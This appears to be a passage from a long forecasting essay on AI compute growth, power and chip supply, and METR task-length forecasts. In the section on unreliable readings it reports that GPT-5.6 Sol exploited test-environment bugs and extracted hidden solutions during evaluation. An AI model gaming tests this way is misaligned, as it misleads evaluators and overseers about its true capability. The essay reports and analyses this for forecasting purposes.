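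OpenAI's power supply has grown even faster than the largest site's. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. If a third of a company's power goes to training, the company needs 18 GW to do a 6 GW run. OpenAI would have that at the start of 2028 if its supply kept tripling every year, and in mid-2030 if it grew only 1.65x a year.

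### Chip output since 2024

Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. This is slightly above the middle of the 1.9x to 2.9x range implied by the 2024 study. Growth had been about 6x in 2023, when ChatGPT set off a rush for H100s, so extending the 2023 rate would have produced a much less accurate forecast.

A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts annual growth in "compute capacity" at 2.6x. This figure is based on chip sales and measures the most 8-bit operations the hardware can perform. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that the data count chips on delivery, although installation can take longer, and that chips in use seldom reach their top speed. The figure therefore describes potential computing power, including chips not yet installed. Total stock and yearly sales grow at the same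 rate if growth is steady, so 2.6x agrees well with the quarterly figure.

Epoch AI had earlier estimated that total capacity had grown 3.3x a year since 2022. Recent figures are lower partly because growth returned to normal after 2023. Growth may also have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had not yet entered the sales figures. Google's supply showed no such pause. Its partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the total computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. Those chips are equivalent to 2 million H100s, as many as the study had expected Nvidia to ship in all of 2024.

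The total stock is also growing fast enough. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the world had 1.5 to 3.5 million H100-equivalents at the start of that year. By the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, manufacturers had sold 20.2 million, about as many as a single run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need. If the stock grows 2.5x a year, it will pass 100 million in autumn 2027, and even at 1.5x a year it will do so by the end of 2029. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave an earlier total of just over 15 million, which would delay the autumn 2027 date by only about four months.

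The study was right about which parts would be scarce. According to a March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in 2025 were packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not processors. The shortage did not keep chip output below the projected range, because Epoch AI had already based that range on how fast packaging and memory could expand. Lowering the range for a memory shortage would have counted the same constraint twice.

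Memory may limit service to customers more than it limits training. AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, must hold a lot of text in memory. Epoch AI argued in 2026 that a shortage of computing power for such work was probably near. Hardware is improving faster for this use than for others, and capacity for running agents grew 4.6x in the year when raw computing power grew 2.6x. If demand grows even faster, developers may find it more profitable to rent their chips to customers than to train a larger model. The largest training run would then fall short of the trend even though there were enough chips for it.

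### Longer lead times

In 2025 Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that growth in compute would slow because larger clusters take longer to build. A company that wants a few thousand more chips can rent them in an existing data centre. To get many more, it needs a new data centre, then new power plants, and eventually new chip factories, each of which takes longer to build than the last. Investors also have to commit money before they know whether the previous expansion paid off. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, also from 2025, argued that growth was likely to stay on trend, so people at the institute disagreed about whether to adjust the trend forecast.

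The wait for new data centres slows growth only while it is getting longer. If every data centre took three years and companies started 4x as much capacity each year as the year before, they would also finish 4x as much each year, three years later. But if the wait lengthened by a year over four years of project starts, those projects would be finished over five years, and growth would fall from 4x a year to about 3x.

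The effect is larger if investors wait for results before paying for the next expansion. At 4x a year, compute grows tenfold about every 20 months. If waiting adds a year to each tenfold increase, growth falls to 2.4x a year.

Construction times give the argument some support. Among the sites Epoch AI had tracked by 2025, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. These figures leave out the time spent beforehand on finding land, arranging power and raising money. They also use the earliest date each site was expected to reach 1 GW, and the delays of 2026 suggest that actual times were often longer.

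Sites that set a new record for computing power are also about to become less frequent. The record has grown 3.3x a year since August 2024. But in June 2026 Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2, which has 1.1 million H100-equivalents, until the second half of 2027. If the trend continued, the largest site would have about 3.6 million by September 2027, more than three times as many as Colossus 2.

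Much larger sites are due soon afterwards, including Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. Epoch AI calls this a return to trend, although the trend line will have reached about 5.3 million by then. From July 2026 to January 2028, the record would grow only 2.2x a year. This is the kind of slowdown Edelman and Ho predicted, but the projection depends on a few construction schedules, and a developer can avoid the slowdown by linking several sites.

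### What to look for by 2028

The trend, which Epoch AI did not adjust, reaches 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP in August 2028. A more cautious analyst in 2024 might have limited growth to 2.5x a year, close to the middle of the study's projection for chip output, and forecast 2 × 10^27 FLOP for the same date. The midpoint of these forecasts on a logarithmic scale is 5 × 10^27 FLOP. If the largest training run by then uses less than that, the cautious forecast will have been more accurate than the trend.

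So far, the trend has been more accurate than the cautious forecast. Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, was nearly three times the size the trend predicted for that date. The cautious forecast will be closer for 2028 only if the largest run grows by less than about 2.1x a year from Grok 4's level, so growth could slow considerably and leaving the trend unadjusted in 2024 would still have been the better choice. However, if no secret run has exceeded Grok 4, the record was already slightly below the trend by August 2026.

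The largest training run in 2028 could be small even if power and chips had not run out. Colossus 2 alone could do 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP in about 170 days if it ran 8-bit training on all its chips at 40% of their top speed, but its owner might prefer to use the chips for experiments or customers. To tell whether supply is the problem, we would have to look directly at the supply of power and chips.

For chips, a useful threshold is 45 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2027. If fewer were sold, the stock would have grown by under 1.5x a year, too slowly to reach 100 million by the end of 2029. For power, the test is whether sites such as Fairwater Wisconsin open on time. If the largest site were still at 1.2 GW in mid-2028, the record for site size would have to grow about 1.8x a year to reach 5.6 GW by the end of 2030. That is slower than its recent growth, but it would have to start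 right after a long period without growth.

The leading developers' share of the world's chips may be the most important number. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing power has been growing about 4x a year, faster than the world's total, which can't continue forever. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's 1.9 GW was probably between 6% and 10% of the world's AI power. If it can get at most a quarter, and the total grows 2.5x a year, it will reach that share between late 2027 and early 2029. Its growth would then have to slow to the rate of chip production, unless manufacturers expanded much faster than they do now.

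By 2028, a slowdown at the leading developers could therefore mean either that they had reached the limit on chips or that they no longer wanted to expand so quickly. Rental prices would help distinguish the two. If developers wanted more chips than manufacturers could supply, the price of renting existing chips should rise, whereas weak demand would leave chips idle and push the price down.

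## Limits applied to AI capability: task-length forecasts under slower compute growth

A ceiling on power or chips limits how much compute developers can use, but it only indirectly limits what their models can do, because better algorithms get more out of each chip. Forecasting capability therefore requires a way to convert compute into performance. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, November 2025) derives a formula that converts slower compute growth into slower growth of the time horizon. The formula implies that some milestones could arrive years later than on the unadjusted trend.

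### From compute to task length

The formula starts from effective compute, which is training compute, C, multiplied by A, a number that measures how efficient algorithms have become. If new algorithms get the same result from half the operations, A doubles. The 50% time horizon, Y, depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Growth rates here are logarithmic, so half of 4x a year is 2x a year. It follows that

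growth of Y = γ × (growth of A + growth of C)

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%.

Algorithms improve through research, and Whitfill and colleagues assume that what limits research is experimental compute, E, the computing power developers use to try out ideas:

growth of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

More experiments speed up progress, while β allows for ideas getting harder to find as algorithms improve. If E grows steadily, the two effects settle into a balance. When A grows too slowly, the fraction rises and progress speeds up, and when A grows too fast, the fraction falls. In balance, the top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same rate, so

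growth of A = (λ / β) × growth of E

At recent rates of compute growth, half of any departure from this balance disappears within months. If training and experimental compute both keep pace with a company's total research compute, then

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

The paper gives values of about 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, which make the multiplier about 0.89. If compute grows 4x a year, the horizon grows 3.4x a year and doubles about every 7 months. If compute growth slows to 2x a year, the horizon grows about 1.8x a year and takes nearly 14 months to double.

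These forecasts require the multiplier γ to stay constant. From 2018 to 2025, OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons both grew at roughly constant and nearly equal rates, which implies a constant γ within the model. But this doesn't show that compute growth caused the horizon growth, because anything else that grew exponentially over those years would fit about as well. A change in the growth rate of compute would be a much better test, because if compute drives the horizon, the horizon's growth rate should change too.

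### The test on Llama and Qwen models

The theory can also be tested on existing models. When models share the same algorithms, A is fixed, so plotting horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with slope γ. Model families with different algorithms should have the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families that each come in several sizes trained by much the same method. They mostly inferred the horizons from scores on benchmarks other than METR's, but they also ran METR's tasks on the Llama models, with less care than METR normally takes.

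A single slope fitted the 30 data points fairly well, explaining about 91% of the variation that remained after each model family was given its own starting level on each benchmark (R² = 0.906). The trend levelled off among the largest models, possibly because Meta had trained all the Llama sizes on the same text, which left the largest short of data. To correct for this, the researchers replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have produced the same training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. This raised the R² to 0.949.

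They do not regard the result as decisive, because it covers only two families, over about four orders of magnitude of compute, and some of the levelling off remained after the correction. A curve whose slope falls as compute rises fitted slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. That curve implies a seven-year delay for week-long tasks, compared with two years under the constant slope.

The test also covers only γ, the link from compute to task length. It provides no evidence that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress, even though the term for that effect, λ/β, accounts for nearly half of the multiplier. Both model families date from 2024, before developers generally used large amounts of reinforcement learning to make models reason, so their slope may not apply to the models that have set records since.

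### Delays of four and seven years

Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's own forecast of its spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate, and that growth after 2030 would continue at the 2029–2030 pace. On this path, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then more slowly.

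On the unadjusted trend, AI would complete one-month tasks (167 working hours, by METR's count) at 50% success in 2029. Adjusting for slower compute growth moves that date to 2033. At 80% success, the delay is seven years.

The delay is longer at 80% because models reach a given task length at 80% success later than at 50%, so more of the progress toward it comes after the slowdown begins. Suppose growth drops to a third of its old rate at the start of 2028. A milestone due one year later on the old trend would then take three years, a delay of two, and one due three years later would take nine, a delay of six. Small disagreements about when the slowdown starts, or how good models are when it does, can move a distant milestone by years. The researchers describe the scenario as mainly illustrative, which seems right.

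### Research by AI systems

Treating experimental compute as the only input to algorithmic progress rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve the algorithms, the better algorithms produce better AI researchers, and progress accelerates without extra chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model is accurate only while compute is the bottleneck, or until such an acceleration begins.

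In another version of the model, progress also depends on human researchers. OpenAI's staff had been growing about 1.6x a year. In this version, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%, so including researchers changes the forecast only slightly.

AI agents that do research might make much more difference than hiring people. On the same estimates, research labour would have to grow about 6.7x a year to make up for a fall in compute growth from 4x to 2x. No company could hire that fast, but it might be able to add AI agents at that rate. However, the calculation assumes that labour can keep replacing compute. An experiment that needs 10,000 chips still needs them no matter how many agents are proposing experiments, and the agents need chips too.

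According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic investigating how much AI was speeding up research there. They reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times for this speedup. METR was confident that faster compute growth was not the cause, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it considered that share very uncertain.

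If METR is right, the compute-only model is already missing an important input, and its forecast delays are probably too long. But outsiders cannot check most of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted it. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would be the most useful part for forecasting the effect of limits. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data to progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

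There are other explanations for the speed-up. METR acknowledged that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding fits the compute-based model better than METR's does.

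### The forecast a year later

Later reports put OpenAI's compute plans higher than the ones in the paper. The forecast depends on how much compute grows in total before it slows. In OpenAI's past data, the horizon roughly doubled each time compute doubled. If OpenAI had twice as much compute in 2028 as the paper assumed, the horizon would therefore be about twice as long. That would put it 7 months ahead of the forecast at the old pace, or 21 months ahead if growth then fell to a third of its old rate. Whitfill and colleagues provide an online calculator that converts any compute path into a horizon path, so this part of the forecast is easy to revise.

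The observed growth in task length is harder to reconcile with the model. The forecast relied on a doubling time of about 7 months, but by January 2026, METR had measured a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the update has task length doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about 10x a year.

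With a one-to-one ratio, research compute would have had to grow about 10x a year too, but OpenAI's computing power has been growing about 4x a year. So either each unit of compute has started to yield more, as it might with reinforcement learning, or something other than compute has been speeding up progress. Changes in METR's tasks may also explain part of the difference. Slower compute growth would still matter in all these cases, but halving that growth might not halve the growth of the horizon.

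The 2033 date could prove wrong before any slowdown happens. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means 40 hours, one-month tasks are just over two doublings away. Models would reach them in spring 2027 at the reported pace, or in late 2027 at the old pace of one doubling every 7 months.

That would make the paper's baseline forecast of one-month tasks in 2029 wrong, but it wouldn't test the adjustment. The adjusted and unadjusted forecasts assume nearly the same growth until about 2028, so the forecast value added up to then will be close to zero whatever happens. If growth then slowed from 3.6x to about 1.5x a year, a third of the earlier rate on a log scale, the two forecasts would differ by a factor of 2.4 after one year and 5.5 after two. METR's error bars have been a factor of about 2 in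 each direction, so its measurements are unlikely to show clearly which forecast is more accurate before 2029.

Even then, a forecaster would need to score the compute path separately from the conversion formula. OpenAI may find more money, or the longer construction times discussed earlier may slow its compute growth sooner. If compute growth never falls, the adjusted forecast will be wrong, but the claim about what happens when growth falls will remain untested.

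### Why the longest readings are unreliable

METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the task suite it used until November 2026. To find a model's time horizon, METR fits an S-shaped curve of the model's success rate against the time each task takes a skilled person, then reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The fit needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, so once a model can do nearly everything in the suite, there is little evidence about where its success rate would drop to 50%.

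By METR's count, only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five tasks were meant to take 16 hours or longer.

Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a wide interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. One of METR's own researchers has pointed out that if METR systematically misjudged how long its untimed tasks take, that alone could distort the trend.

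Cheating also makes task horizons hard to measure. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. Its estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours depending on how METR scored these attempts, and METR considered neither figure reliable.

Readings at 80% success have a further weakness, which a lead author on METR's original paper explains. The fitted curve has only two parameters, so the 80% horizon is not fully independent of the 50% one. If a model gets better at very hard tasks, its curve can flatten, which lowers its 80% horizon.

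The November update added much longer tasks, which should make readings such as Astra's less fragile, although new readings are no longer strictly comparable with old ones. It also added work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An accurate forecast of the time horizon can therefore still mislead readers who take it as a measure of general ability.

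### Reinforcement learning and the expected slowdown

Reinforcement learning faces a more immediate limit. In late 2024 it started at only about a hundredth of pre-training compute, but once it takes up a large share of total compute, it can grow only as fast as the total.

The formula for a trend meeting a moving ceiling gives a rough date. If compute for reinforcement learning grew 100x a year while pre-training compute grew 4x, the two would be equal after

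ln(100) / ln(100 / 4) = 1.4 years

which is early 2026. The 100x is only an illustration. By this reasoning, some forecasters in early 2026 expected the fast gains to end that year or the next, with the doubling time returning to about seven months.

There was good reason to connect the fast gains with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check answers. Developers had not focused on the kind of task in another test, WeirdML V2. Progress on that test had not sped up in the same way, though it had little data from before reasoning models.

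The table compares the earliest version of the prediction, in which the slowdown is complete by the end of 2026, with the outcome, a 40-hour horizon for GPT-6 Astra. Each path starts from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about 5 hours in November 2025.

| Path | Forecast for September 2026 | Log error |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.5 months throughout | 32 hours | −0.10 |
| Slowing steadily to 7 months by the end of 2026 | 23 hours | −0.24 |
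| Doubling every 7 months throughout | 13 hours | −0.50 |

The gradual slowdown has a forecast value added of −0.14 and the immediate one −0.40. The gradual slowdown would have beaten the fast trend if the outcome had been below about 27 hours. That is not far from 40 hours, given METR's usual error bars and the change of task suite, so the result is only weak evidence against the prediction. A slowdown that starts in 2027 would have produced the same path so far.

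The reported 3.6-month doubling time does not rule out a recent slowdown. The central estimates imply that the horizon doubled about every four months from Opus 4.6 to Astra. The low end of the interval for Opus 4.6 implies a doubling every two and a half months, while the high end implies no growth.

Figures from actual research work give less support to the fast trend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's research tasks without help.

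| Human time the task requires | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's type of curve to these figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of five months. The 80% horizon rises from about 13 minutes to 16 over the same period. This calculation is crude because it uses two data points for each month, and the 80% figures lie far outside the measured range. But Naam, who uses more of the data and adjusts for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, also gets an 80% horizon of 16 minutes and finds that it grew slowly.

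The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates on METR's benchmark but seem to have diverged at OpenAI. A forecaster who expected gains to slow could therefore be wrong about the benchmark but right about how quickly agents become reliable at work. This conclusion assumes that the two measures use comparable tasks, but researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve.

### Individual and panel forecasts for the end of 2026

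Most people who forecast the horizon for 2026 were too cautious. One of them was Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR and whose 2020 spending forecasts had held up fairly well. In January, the long-run trend implied a 50% horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she raised this to 24 hours because recent growth might be faster, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By early March, she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

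If Astra's horizon is 40 hours, the forecaster's median has a log error of −0.22, compared with −0.30 for a trend forecast of 20 hours. Her upward adjustment therefore had a value added of +0.08. Using METR's older task suite and fitting only models released since 2024 would have given a doubling time of 109 days and a forecast of about 47 hours for the end of the year, which is closer to 40 than her median was.

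From April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public to forecast the longest 80% horizon any model would achieve by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a reading of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

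The record is probably much higher by now. Naam compares OpenAI's internal 80% horizon of 16 minutes with the METR horizon expected from a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The expected horizon is 33 times as long, or about 8.8 hours. Because that is inferred from other tests, the table scores the forecasts against both figures. The trends start from 1.5 hours on April 20 and use the doubling times METR had published in January.

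| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Hours | Log error if the record is 3.1 hours | Log error if it is 8.8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public's median | 3.0 | −0.01 | −0.47 |
| Experts' median | 3.4 | +0.04 | −0.41 |
| Superforecasters' median | 3.5 | +0.05 | −0.40 |
| Trend since 2019 | 3.7 | +0.08 | −0.38 |
| Trend since 2023 | 5.8 | +0.27 | −0.18 |
| Trend since 2024 | 11.0 | +0.55 | +0.10 |

The experts' median was close to the trend since 2019, so their value added against that baseline was almost zero. Against the trend since 2024, it is +0.51 if the record remains 3.1 hours and −0.31 if the record is 8.8 hours. The −0.31 looks more likely to be close to correct, because Astra's 50% horizon is well above the 16 hours at which METR's Mythos reading became unreliable. Counting from the release of the model that held the record in April, instead of from the start of the survey, would raise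 all three trend forecasts.

The panel's longer-range answers are much further from the trend. The median expert expected 80% success on eight-hour tasks by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Even the slow trend since 2019 reaches eight hours in August 2027. The experts' two medians imply that the horizon would more than double in the last eight months of 2026 and then take roughly three years to double again. If Naam's comparison is accurate, models have already reached eight hours on METR's scale.

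The Institute's summary gives no reasons for these forecasts, though people worried about compute, data or money might well predict such a sharp slowdown. The survey included a question about what would enable or block artificial general intelligence by 2040, but the summary omits the answers. Without having a particular shortage in mind, the panelists may have doubted that exponential growth would last, or they may have answered the two questions inconsistently. Their medians are judgmental forecasts that differ from the trend, and we can't count them as adjustments for constraints.
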